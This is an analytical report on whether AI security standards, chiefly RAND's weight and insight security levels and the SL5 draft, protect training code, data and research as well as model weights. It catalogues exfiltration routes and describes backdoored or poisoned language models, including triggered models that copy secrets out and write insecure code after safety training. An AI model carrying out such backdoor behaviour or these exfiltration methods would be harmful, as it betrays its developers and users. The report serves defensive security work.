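# How far AI security standards and developers' commitments reach beyond model weights

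## The assets an AI developer has to protect

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Developers make these models from three inputs: computing power, data and algorithms. During pretraining, software feeds the model an enormous amount of text, often with images and sound, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. Post-training then uses worked examples, ratings of the model's answers and practice on problems with checkable solutions to turn this predictor into a usable assistant. Finally, the developer runs the model on servers for its customers, a step called inference. Each stage produces assets that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service might want, and these assets differ in physical form as well as value.

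Most public work on securing frontier AI has concentrated on one asset, the model weights. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, established this focus with *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, extended the same method to the techniques used to develop the models.

### What each asset physically is

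Developers who publish nearly everything provide the clearest inventory of what a closed company keeps. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models from a Swiss public project and lists what was released: nine repositories of weights from successive training stages, fourteen of code, seven of datasets that the team assembled or curated, the recipes that tie these together, and a written charter of the values that guide the models' behaviour. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar set for another open model, including the proportions in which its developers mixed their data. Such releases are rare. As Xu and colleagues observe, the most capable models are available only through their owners' interfaces, and even the strongest open releases usually consist of weights alone.

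Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored in very large files. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion numbers. Copying that much over a steady 100-megabit connection takes nearly a day and a half. RAND argued in 2024 that the size of the weights makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or stop, and that most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the whole file freely.

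Training code is ordinary software. For Apertus it includes the program that runs pretraining across thousands of processors, the tools that convert text, images and sound into the units a model reads, the post-training programs and the tests. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a complete custom training system can run to tens of thousands of lines. That much code takes a lot of engineering to write, but at forty characters a line, fifty thousand lines come to only two megabytes, roughly a millionth of the size of Kimi K3's weights. Engineers have to open and edit the code every day.

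Training datasets are also large. The first Apertus models were trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words, about four for every three English words). But much of the raw material is not secret, because developers scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. RAND gave this as a reason for leaving training data out of its 2024 study. The parts that only the developer has are mostly its selection and cleaning of the data and the material it commissioned, such as people's ratings of a model's answers.

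Research plans and results are the hardest asset to delimit. They include proposals for the next model, experiment logs, internal write-ups, and what the staff remember. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a 120-billion-parameter model, distinguishes the weights and code, which the model's developers released, from "internal evidence": saved logs, intermediate copies of the model and records of training sessions, which show how the model was made in more detail than the code can. Research results also include failures. A team that has tried twenty ways of stabilising a training run and seen nineteen fail knows where not to spend money, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in the coding scheme they applied to their expert discussions, count knowing what does not work as part of an insight.

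Figures for DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, give some idea of what this knowledge costs. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimated the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two sums measure different things, so the difference between them is not the cost of the research, but it does suggest that the final run can be a small part of the total effort.

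Know-how here means algorithmic insights, training code, research plans and methods of building datasets, whether they are written down or in people's heads. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people use but have not written down.

### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Algorithmic insight is RAND's term, and the 2026 report gives it a definition. It means a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves the efficiency, performance, deployability or some similar feature of AI systems. The idea and its working implementation both qualify. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights into three categories by the stage at which they apply:

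- Training-time insights change how a developer builds the base model. An example is the 2022 "Chinchilla" result, which showed that for a fixed amount of computing many developers would do better with more data and a smaller model.
- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.
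- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and the large model checks it, which shortens the wait.

All three examples are now public, so they illustrate what RAND means but would no longer qualify. The definition excludes general machine-learning knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. It also excludes computing power, raw datasets and the weights.

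The exclusion of data doesn't cover new ways of cleaning or curating text at scale, which count as insights, but it does cover the resulting text. In practice the distinction is blurry, and RAND's own examples of data strategies include The Pile, an 800-gigabyte dataset. Someone who obtains a well-filtered dataset can compare it with the public web and work out a good deal about the filter. Weights can reveal insights in the same way. RAND noted in 2024 that a thief might infer a model's architecture, the structure its developers fix before training, from the layout of the weight file.

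The definition depends largely on the word "materially", but RAND sets no threshold for it, so companies have to decide for themselves which of their techniques are sensitive. Most of the twenty experts on the panel that helped shape the definition were security specialists, and one had expertise in AI research.

### Six properties, applied to a training recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe each insight by six properties rather than matching particular safeguards to particular types of insight, because one insight usually exists in several forms at once. Four properties affect how hard the insight is to protect (size, access, medium and observability), and two affect how much a thief would want it (transferability and shelf life). Suppose, for example, that a company has found a training recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that reaches a given level of capability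 with far less computing than its rivals need. In RAND's illustration, such a recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Size is how much information a thief has to take. The full training recipe, with its code and settings, may be too long for anyone to memorise, while its central idea may fit into a few sentences. Access is how many people need the recipe for their jobs. These are the inventors, the engineers who run the training, some of the support staff, and probably colleagues on the data team who must choose material to suit it. The medium is where the recipe is held. It exists in code, internal documents and its developers' memories, so an intruder can copy files, steal a document or get somebody to talk. Observability is whether outsiders can detect the recipe from the product. They probably cannot, since a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. By contrast, once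 reasoning models were on the market, every competitor could see the idea behind them, which is to work through a problem at length before answering.

Transferability is whether the recipe would work on other model designs, tasks and chips. Few thieves will want a recipe that depends on one company's unusual hardware. A recipe's shelf life ends when somebody finds a better method or a rival discovers the same one. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a recipe that halves the computing needed gives its owner a lead of about eight months over the field's average progress, and less if a rival is already close to finding it.

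Valuable assets are not always easy to protect. Participants in RAND's workshop thought the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, was compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call. The size of model weights slows a thief down, but an idea that compact has no such protection.

### What a thief gains

A stolen weight file gives a thief a working model without a research programme or training run, and the thief can alter the model's behaviour with further training. RAND listed two things the thief would still need, which are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the file may reveal. The largest models need substantial computing power. For example, the listing for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* on Dell's model hub gives a server with Nvidia B300 processors as the compatible machine.

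Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who obtained RLHF before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more usable. The gain from such an insight carries over from one generation of models to the next, which is why RAND considers some insights strategically more valuable than any single model. But a training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and skilled engineers to carry it out, and anyone else would have to sell it or find a narrower use for it. Few could therefore benefit from stolen pretraining techniques, though they probably include the governments and large companies best able to steal them. Many more could benefit from post-training and inference techniques, because a small team can apply them cheaply to a model that someone else has already released.

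### Attackers and security levels

RAND grades attackers by the resources behind a single operation. Both reports use the same five-step scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and each step sets a rough upper limit on those resources.

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
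| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spy or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; an insider has far less money but real access |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers such as intercepting communications |
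| OC5 | Top state's priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. It places insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes a comparable investment, but OC3's million-dollar budget has little to do with a researcher who already knows the recipe.

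Weight security levels WSL1 to WSL5, called SL1 to SL5 in the 2024 report, describe the protection RAND judges necessary to stop the attacker class of the same number from stealing weights. Insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5 do the same for algorithmic insights, and their measures add to those for weights. At the fifth level, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority operations. A company can aim for different levels on the two scales, such as WSL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

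### Theft and tampering

Both RAND scales deal with theft and leakage, which security specialists call a loss of confidentiality. Tampering, in which someone secretly changes an asset without taking it, is a loss of integrity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives stolen weights as the typical threat to confidentiality and a backdoored model, one that misbehaves when it meets a hidden trigger, as the typical threat to integrity. An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the developer's systems. *AI Integrity* cites Anthropic research which found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to do this in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Secrecy is therefore a poor measure of how well a developer has protected a dataset, since public web text can be worthless to a thief and still be a saboteur's best means of compromising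 a model.

Theft can also help attackers tamper with a model. In a hypothetical scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives break into an AI company, learn how its data filters work, and then flood public code repositories with poisoned examples that will get past the filters. The operatives use knowledge of a filtering method, which is an algorithmic insight under RAND's definition.

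### Explicit, incidental and no coverage

Security standards, company commitments and laws cover these assets unevenly, and this report uses three marks to record the differences. Coverage is explicit if the text names the asset and attaches some protection to it, incidental if the asset is protected only as a side effect of a measure meant for something else, and absent otherwise.

If a training recipe is stored on a researcher's laptop, a standard for weights that requires all staff to log in with a second factor gives the recipe some incidental protection. A rule that weights must stay on servers and off laptops, which is part of RAND's second security level for weights, does not protect the recipe. A rule that only people on an approved list may open the recipe covers it explicitly. Mentioning an asset is not the same as covering it. RAND's 2024 report, for example, names source code,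 training data and architecture to place them outside its scope.

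## Standards for protecting model weights

When RAND published its 2024 report on model weights, AI companies had begun to publish safety policies that promised security in proportion to a model's dangers but contained no concrete security plans. RAND offered its five security levels as a rough blueprint. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and described the levels as benchmarks for calibration, not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

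### Why RAND chose the weights

RAND concentrated on weights because of both risk and feasibility. On risk, the weights are the product of everything a developer has spent on computing, data and research. Estimates at the time put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. A thief could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, without restrictions or monitoring.

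RAND chose to focus on model weights partly because ordinary security methods were more likely to work on them than on the model's architecture. The architecture contains far less information than the weights, so an engineer can memorize it, and many more people need to know it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run faster. Feasibility is a sensible reason to start with the weights, but it doesn't show that the other assets matter less. RAND itself called the secrecy of source code, data and architecture crucial to overall security.

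### The 38 attack vectors

An attack vector is one distinct way for an attacker to reach a protected asset. RAND listed 38 of them in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the vendor has fixed but the target has not patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
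| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a deliberate weakness in an encryption method |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a machine's electromagnetic emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected USB drive where staff will find it |
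| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with software that the developer installs |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or training a spy to apply for a job |

An attack vector qualified if there was evidence of successful real-world use, if several experts testified that such attacks had happened in secret, or if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each of the five attacker classes, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic protection. RAND assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks, then adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for amateurs, opportunists and criminal groups but higher for states. Many companies may have no defence against these eight because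 they never needed one against weaker attackers.

Two of the 38 attacks, model extraction and model distillation, copy a model through its answers and so apply only to models. The other 36 are ways into a company, and most would work just as well for stealing training code. A few would work better for stealing training secrets. A hidden microphone, for example, can help someone steal weights by picking up a password or material for blackmail, but it may record the details of a training recipe directly.

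RAND considered five environments where developers must protect weights: training, research on large trained models, internal use, public access over the internet, and installations run by other organisations. It excluded research on smaller models. That makes sense for weights, because few thieves want a small model, but developers commonly test new techniques at small scale, so the exclusion leaves out one of the places where insights originate.

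### The main controls, step by step

A developer first consolidates its copies of the weights. At WSL2, the weights stay on servers, and the security team regulates and monitors every copy on the company's network. At WSL3, the developer manages storage centrally and keeps the weights on dedicated machines. RAND treats consolidation as a precondition for many of the other protections, because guarding one copy well doesn't help if a thief can find another.

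Next it cuts the number of ways to reach those copies. At WSL3, authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and that software has as little code as possible and uses as little outside code as possible. At WSL4, every external interface runs on specialised hardware. These measures are meant to shrink the attack surface, the points where an attacker could try to get in, until the security team can inspect all of it, by hand if necessary.

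Requirements for limiting and logging access grow stricter with each level. WSL1 includes access control and an access log. WSL2 adds physical security keys and a log of every sensitive interaction. From WSL3, sensitive operations need approval from more than one person, and staff and software monitor for unusual behaviour. WSL4 adds hardware protection for the logs. The experts disagreed sharply over how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary or unworkable. To get around the dispute, RAND suggested better interfaces that let people use a model without being able to copy it.

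RAND left insiders out of the WSL2 threat model, though it warned that they are one of the largest risks to a company at that level. WSL3 adds staff vetting and monitoring, an insider threat programme and a channel for reporting security risks. WSL4 adds periodic tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors, who can use financial leverage to press for access.

The last step is to isolate the weights. At WSL4 they sit in isolated storage with a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave, and the developer uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of the processor. At WSL5 all weights except those serving customers move to a network with no outside connection, under rules that would stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. The number of independent security layers rises from two at WSL3 to four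 at WSL4 and eight at WSL5. In 2024 RAND judged WSL5 out of reach and thought that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

### Which controls also protect code and documents

All five levels include a category called "Security of Network and Other (Nonweight) Sensitive Assets". RAND's overview of the levels doesn't list those assets or attach measures to any one of them, but the measures still protect them incidentally. Fast patching helps secure code repositories as well as weight servers. Strong authentication, disk encryption and email filtering protect whatever is on an engineer's laptop. WSL2 includes the careful disposal of printed material, which is presumably meant to protect information other than weights, since a weight file can be several terabytes. It also requires a review of suppliers' security, and RAND counts code-hosting services and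 security tools with access to a company's code among the suppliers whose compromise could expose it.

An insider threat programme also gives some protection to know-how. Vetting staff reduces the chance that they will pass on either files or ideas. Monitoring protects know-how less, because WSL3 and WSL4 direct most of it at interactions with the weights, and a researcher who never opens the weight file will generate few records.

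The experts largely agreed on the measures for WSL1 and WSL2, which are mostly general good practice. They disagreed most about WSL4 and WSL5, especially over measures likely to slow down work. So the measures in RAND's scheme with the most expert support are also the ones that most protect other assets. A company that reached WSL2 for its weights would also considerably improve the security of its code and documents, but only against the opportunistic attackers WSL2 is meant to stop.

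Other controls protect weights but not know-how, because people can use weights without reading them. A copy-resistant interface works because a researcher can adjust or test a model without reading a trillion numbers, but nobody can use a training recipe without reading it. Confidential computing can keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip, but a document has to be in plain text for someone to read it.

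Insights are much harder to gather in one place than weights because, as RAND observed in 2026, they are spread across communications and people as well as files. Training code falls between the two. A developer can keep it in one central repository and log who opens it, but many engineers will always need access to it and could copy it. Limiting access to a few dozen people may be tolerable for the weight file, but the same limit on the code would stop most engineering work.

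### What a limit on outgoing data does

The limit on outgoing data shows the difference most clearly, because its effect can be calculated. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it through a connection limited to 1 megabit per second would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. Sending a written training recipe of 60 kilobytes (480,000 bits), roughly twenty pages of text, would take about half a second.

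| Asset | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training text, 15 trillion tokens at about 4 bytes each | 60 terabytes | 15 years |
| Weights, 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 185 days |
| Training code, 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds |
| Written training recipe | 60 kilobytes | 0.5 seconds |

A limit on outbound data is a strong defence for weights. It works even if an attacker has broken every other defence undetected, and the theft would take half a year, which gives the security team many chances to notice. But a thief can shorten that time by shrinking the file first. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 at little more than half a byte per parameter, and at that size a trillion-parameter model could be copied out in about 52 days. Developers therefore have to base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing.

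Adjusting the limit in this way cannot protect the recipe. To make copying it take 185 days as well, the developer would have to cut the connection to 0.03 bits per second, or one character every four and a half minutes, which is too slow for any legitimate work. The limit works only when the asset is much larger than the ordinary traffic that has to cross the boundary, and a recipe is text, like the answers, results and reports in that traffic. Software that inspects outgoing messages might catch a copied document, but an insider can reword it, photograph the screen or remember the main points.

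RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits, even for protecting weights. Some considered the limits incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The first view is more plausible for systems that need to send out little data, such as those used only for internal research. A popular public service sends out so much text that a limit low enough to protect the weights could severely restrict the service.

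For datasets, the result depends on which part is secret. The raw text is safe from a slow leak, but most of it is public anyway. The filtering code and the notes explaining why the team chose those filters would leak in seconds.

### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's highest level into draft requirements. Government specialists, data centre operators and engineers at frontier developers gave input. The standard was written for the SL5 Task Force, which still uses the 2024 label, SL5, for the level now called WSL5. The task force is a project inside an American non-profit. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its mission is to give US developers the option to reach this level, which they could activate within three to six months of deciding to.

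Version 0.1, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families. Each starts from an entry in NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and adds guidance for AI developers, so organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what they would have to change. The draft covers only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and staffing, because the task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. A full SL5 programme would need many more controls, so a measure missing from the draft may only have been postponed.

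Thiergart and colleagues define the protected assets more broadly than RAND did in 2024. Their list has four parts:

- "covered models", meaning those that pass a capability threshold set by the developer
- AI research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities
- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model or plant a backdoor
- outputs, which a rival could use to imitate or reverse engineer a model

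They include research because their main use case is a company close to automating AI research. They expect a model's value there to come increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from serving customers. The new techniques would be among such a company's main products.

The design has two rings. The outer ring, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network, and developers, training systems and internal users operate inside it. It contains the Weight Enclaves, sealed areas for systems that need direct access to a covered model. Each enclave occupies a single building, runs only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. Research code and experiments generally run in the outer ring.

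So know-how is protected by the air gap, a serious barrier to hackers, but not by the strictest protections. The paper states that the cap assumes models much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and that a developer needs other controls where this doesn't hold. It also suggests ways to save bandwidth, such as sending high-level experiment plans out of the enclave for less capable models to carry out in the outer ring. This is sound practice for protecting weights, but it means that in an automated laboratory the research plan, possibly the lab's most valuable few pages, crosses the boundary by design.

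The rules for rooms protect know-how more than the rules for networks do. Every place from which people can reach the SL5 Network must be a "Red Zone", built to an adapted version of the standards that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding classified material. The walls must block sound, and the rules ban cameras, microphones and wireless devices. Soundproofing protects researchers' conversations, though it does little to protect a weight file. However, a developer that prioritizes only the security of weights and encryption keys can adopt a smaller subset of the intelligence standards than one that also prioritizes preventing what the draft calls "algorithmic IP theft".

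### Sensitivity levels for staff and assets

Under the standard's personnel rules, a company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a background disclosure modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and also interviews the employee and their referees at the top two levels.

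Obligations increase in the same way. People at the two lowest levels sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring. Those at SenL-3 report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs, those at SenL-4 give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

A position's level depends on its access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure. The inventor of a valuable training recipe could therefore rank below an engineer who maintains the weight servers and understands little of how the company trained the model. Post-employment restrictions would then bind the engineer, even though the inventor knows more that a competitor could use. A rule that only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort partly offsets this, because a researcher who works there daily would need either the top level or a permanent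 escort. The protection of the researcher's knowledge thus depends on where the researcher works, and a company that wanted to avoid escorts might promote many people to a level meant for a few custodians.

The authors doubt that private vetting is good enough against attackers of this class, and suggest that companies may need government help or new legal powers. They also leave open how far a company can monitor its staff in states with strict privacy rules, such as California and Illinois.

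The published standard applies sensitivity levels only to people. Luis Cosio, who co-wrote it, described a broader scheme in a January 2026 comment on Hacker News, under the name luiscosio. In his account, a company also labels its assets by sensitivity, including weights, training data, evaluation sets, tools for AI agents and deployment settings. The label determines who may use an asset, where it may run and whether two people must be present. If the framework works that way, it could extend to training recipes with little change. But a forum comment is weak evidence for what a company would have to do, and his list mentions neither training code nor research findings.

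The marks for the two documents are as follows.

| Asset | RAND's 2024 levels | SL5 standard, version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Explicit | Explicit |
| Training code | Incidental, through patching, authentication and supplier reviews | Explicit, as "software" on the isolated network |
| Training data | Incidental | Explicit against tampering, incidental against theft |
| Written insights and research plans | Incidental | Explicit, as "AI research" on the isolated network |
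| Know-how in people's heads | Incidental, through the insider threat programme | Incidental, through vetting, agreements and room rules |

The SL5 standard covers code and research explicitly but weakly. Thiergart and colleagues name these assets in the threat model and put them behind the air gap, but none of the 43 controls deals specifically with their theft. For data, the standard has detailed controls against one kind of harm, poisoning. Anything from outside must wait in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and a human reviewer examines what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting poisoned data is an unsolved research problem.

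## RAND's security levels for algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report on algorithmic insights on 20 July 2026, four months after the SL5 draft. The July report has more than a hundred controls aimed specifically at the theft of research, arranged in five levels, whereas the SL5 draft has none. The levels are meant to describe what a company would probably have to do if it wanted to protect a particular insight from a particular class of attacker.

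### How twenty experts' opinions became five levels

The method follows the one RAND used for weights in 2024, but with 20 experts instead of 32. Two weeks before the workshop, participants rated attacks and defences on worksheets. Ten of them then met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, under rules that let them share what they heard but not reveal who said it. The other ten contributed separately. The research team also held eight 45-minute online interviews.

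Apart from one AI researcher and one AI safety specialist, the participants came from fields such as security engineering, hardware security and human intelligence (obtaining secrets through people). Such a panel is well placed to judge whether an attack would work, but less so to judge how much a competitor could learn from a glimpse of a whiteboard or how far a rule would slow down research. The 2024 panel was stronger on the last two questions because 18 of its 32 members were working or had worked at frontier AI companies.

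Brass-Gershovich and colleagues coded the discussions and interviews by participants' roles, leaving out people who had only filled in worksheets. The roles in their published coding scheme don't include human intelligence, supply chain attacks or radio attacks. The three human intelligence specialists therefore seem to have contributed only ratings, although some participants had more than one specialism. Workshop participants still called human intelligence the highest-priority threat, so that view did not come simply from specialists promoting their own subject.

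Each expert gave yes-or-no ratings of whether an attack was feasible and whether it could be mitigated, and the research team converted the totals to a scale from 1 to 5. A feasibility score therefore reflects how many experts thought an attack was possible, not how difficult they thought it was. If ten of twenty experts think a criminal group could carry out an attack and ten think it could not, a simple conversion would give a 3, even if none of them consider the attack moderately difficult. An attack that all twenty considered feasible but difficult would score 5. The report does not give the conversion rule, and a later chapter describes the experts as rating feasibility directly on the five-point scale.

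The team then calculated "gap scores", which compare how capable the experts thought an attacker was with how strong they thought the defence was. If most experts believe that a criminal group could get a training recipe out of a departing employee, and few believe that the draft ISL3 measures would prevent it, the gap is wide and the level is too weak. If few experts think an attack feasible and nearly all think the defence adequate, the level may be imposing burdens for little benefit. The team used the gaps to adjust the levels, then asked for comments from the participants and from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers.

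The published report includes none of these scores. The chapter on attacks refers readers to Appendix D for the full results, but Appendix D is about dividing research into compartments, and no table of feasibility or gap scores appears anywhere else. This may be an editing mistake. In 2024, RAND published a score for every attack and every class of attacker, and defined what the scores measured. Without the 2026 equivalents, nobody outside the team can check why a measure belongs at ISL3 instead of ISL2, or how closely the experts agreed. The team also did not test any of the levels against a real or simulated attacker. The levels are best read as organised expert opinion, useful for deciding what to consider but not a measurement of how well the defences work.

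### The 44 ways to steal an insight

To enter the catalogue, an attack vector had to bring a thief directly closer to an insight, be feasible, call for its own defences, differ from the 2024 vectors or need adapting for insights, and be clearly distinguishable from the others. The result is 44 vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 as inherited and six as new:

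- Former employees take knowledge with them, and may not recognise which parts of it belong to their old employer.
- In elicitation, an apparently friendly conversation, often at a conference or online, leads someone to disclose more than they realise.
- External surveillance means watching or listening from outside the building.
- Internal surveillance means hiding a recording device inside, preferably where researchers hold their technical discussions.
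- Shoulder surfing means reading a screen or a whiteboard in person.
- Poisoned training data could teach a model to copy secrets somewhere less secure when it meets a particular trigger.

The first five in this list depend on a person being able to understand an insight by hearing or seeing it. The evidence that they work varies. For shoulder surfing, the authors cite a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to read sensitive information in the offices of 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, about half of them within fifteen minutes. The experiment covered business information in general, and a stranger who reads part of a training recipe over someone's shoulder may not understand it.

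The evidence for the poisoning vector is weaker. The paper cites Anthropic research on models that wrote insecure code when the year in the prompt changed, and kept doing so after standard safety training. This supports the idea of a hidden trigger, but it does not show that an outsider could use poisoned data to make a model find and steal research secrets. The paper calls the attack very sophisticated, and includes it because security staff at frontier companies said they were worried about it.

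The figure of 38 inherited vectors is hard to reconcile with the two published lists. Only 30 of the 2024 vectors appear by name in the 2026 list. The eight missing ones include password guessing, deliberately planted weaknesses in security products, and the imitation of a model through its answers. Eight other vectors in the 2026 list do not appear by name in the 2024 list but are not marked as new.

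| Category | 2024 | 2026 | Added in 2026, marked as new or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | None |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | None |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | None |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | None |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 | Poisoned training data, leaks through coding assistants |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | External and internal surveillance, captured reflections, surveillance through other devices, attacks on network equipment and on nearby devices |
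| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Shoulder surfing, removal of devices |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | Front companies and fake collaborations |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Former employees, elicitation, seduction |
| Total | 38 | 44 | 14 |

The list has changed more than the official count reflects. The four categories about breaking into computer systems shrank from 15 vectors to 10, while the categories covering surveillance, physical access, suppliers and people grew from 18 to 29. The missing vectors still threaten a company's code, so a security team needs both lists. For example, a state's large stock of undisclosed software flaws was a separate vector in 2024, and the state could use those flaws to read a research repository as easily as to reach a weight server.

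Coding assistants are the clearest example of a leak path that scarcely existed a few years ago. A company may give an AI assistant access to its entire codebase to make its suggestions useful. The assistant can then give an engineer suggestions drawn from a sensitive repository that the engineer has no permission to open. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's assistant that let attackers extract code from private repositories.

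### Attacks within reach of amateurs

The experts judged several attack vectors feasible even for amateurs (OC1). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name exposed passwords and access keys, badly configured systems, social engineering (tricking staff into helping), compromised software components and former employees. These attacks rely mainly on the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill. Malicious code planted in an open-source package, for example, may reach many AI developers at once because they all build on the same tools. Tampering with hardware is much harder for amateurs and lone professionals, since it usually takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

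Former employees are hard to classify here, because OC1 attackers start with no access to the company and insiders count as OC3. A researcher who left last month can pass on a training recipe without spending any money. The OC1 rating makes sense if it means that the attack costs almost nothing, but then a company can learn little from it about who is likely to attempt the attack, and can't infer that any amateur could recruit a former employee.

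Some defences also start at a higher level than the ratings would suggest. If defences started at the level where an attack first becomes feasible, as they generally did in 2024, those against the five amateur attacks would belong at ISL1. In the 2026 scheme, formal exit procedures for departing staff begin at ISL2, and the review of outside software components begins at ISL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that they balanced protection against cost when they set the levels, which may explain the later start. The inherited weight measures also give some protection at the lower levels. But a company that stops at ISL1 may not have closed every path that the experts considered open to amateurs.

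### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative. Beyond the measures for weights, the detailed appendix lists 5 measures at ISL1, 16 at ISL2, 37 at ISL3, 39 at ISL4 and 10 at ISL5. The small number at ISL5 is a poor guide to effort, because a single measure at that level can require constructing a building.

#### ISL1: basic protection

ISL1 is for companies that want to stop amateurs, and it would hardly affect researchers' work. Most of it comes from the measures for protecting model weights, such as multifactor login and disk encryption. A company at this level keeps its experimental models off the open internet, blocks macros in office documents, and installs software that detects intruders on its networks and on the machines that hold insights. Staff sign non-disclosure agreements that explicitly mention insights.

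#### ISL2: good practice everywhere

At ISL2, the company applies ordinary good security across the whole organisation to defend against capable professionals looking for easy targets. It encrypts every device that stores insights, manages staff phones centrally and forbids staff to send sensitive research by text message or personal email. It trains researchers on how spies operate and has a protected channel for reporting security problems. It also reviews the risks before training a public model on internal design notes, because users may be able to extract the notes' contents from the model.

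At ISL2, managers also begin to limit sensitive research to the teams that need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge the cost of ISL2 to be low relative to its benefits, but they call this practice a meaningful departure from the open sharing common in AI organisations. Researchers would probably experience it as a departure, because needing a reason to see colleagues' results affects how they work together in a way that installing encryption does not. The summary table includes lists of authorised people at this level, but the detailed text introduces them only at ISL3 and leaves access at ISL2 to managers' judgment.

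#### ISL3: defence against criminals and insiders

ISL3 has to stop organised criminals and the company's own employees, which accounts for much of the increase from 16 measures to 37. Documents carry sensitivity labels, and the file system enforces the rules attached to them. The company divides its research into formal compartments, each open only to named people. To expose insider threats, it screens new staff, runs random spot checks and uses software that learns each user's normal behaviour.

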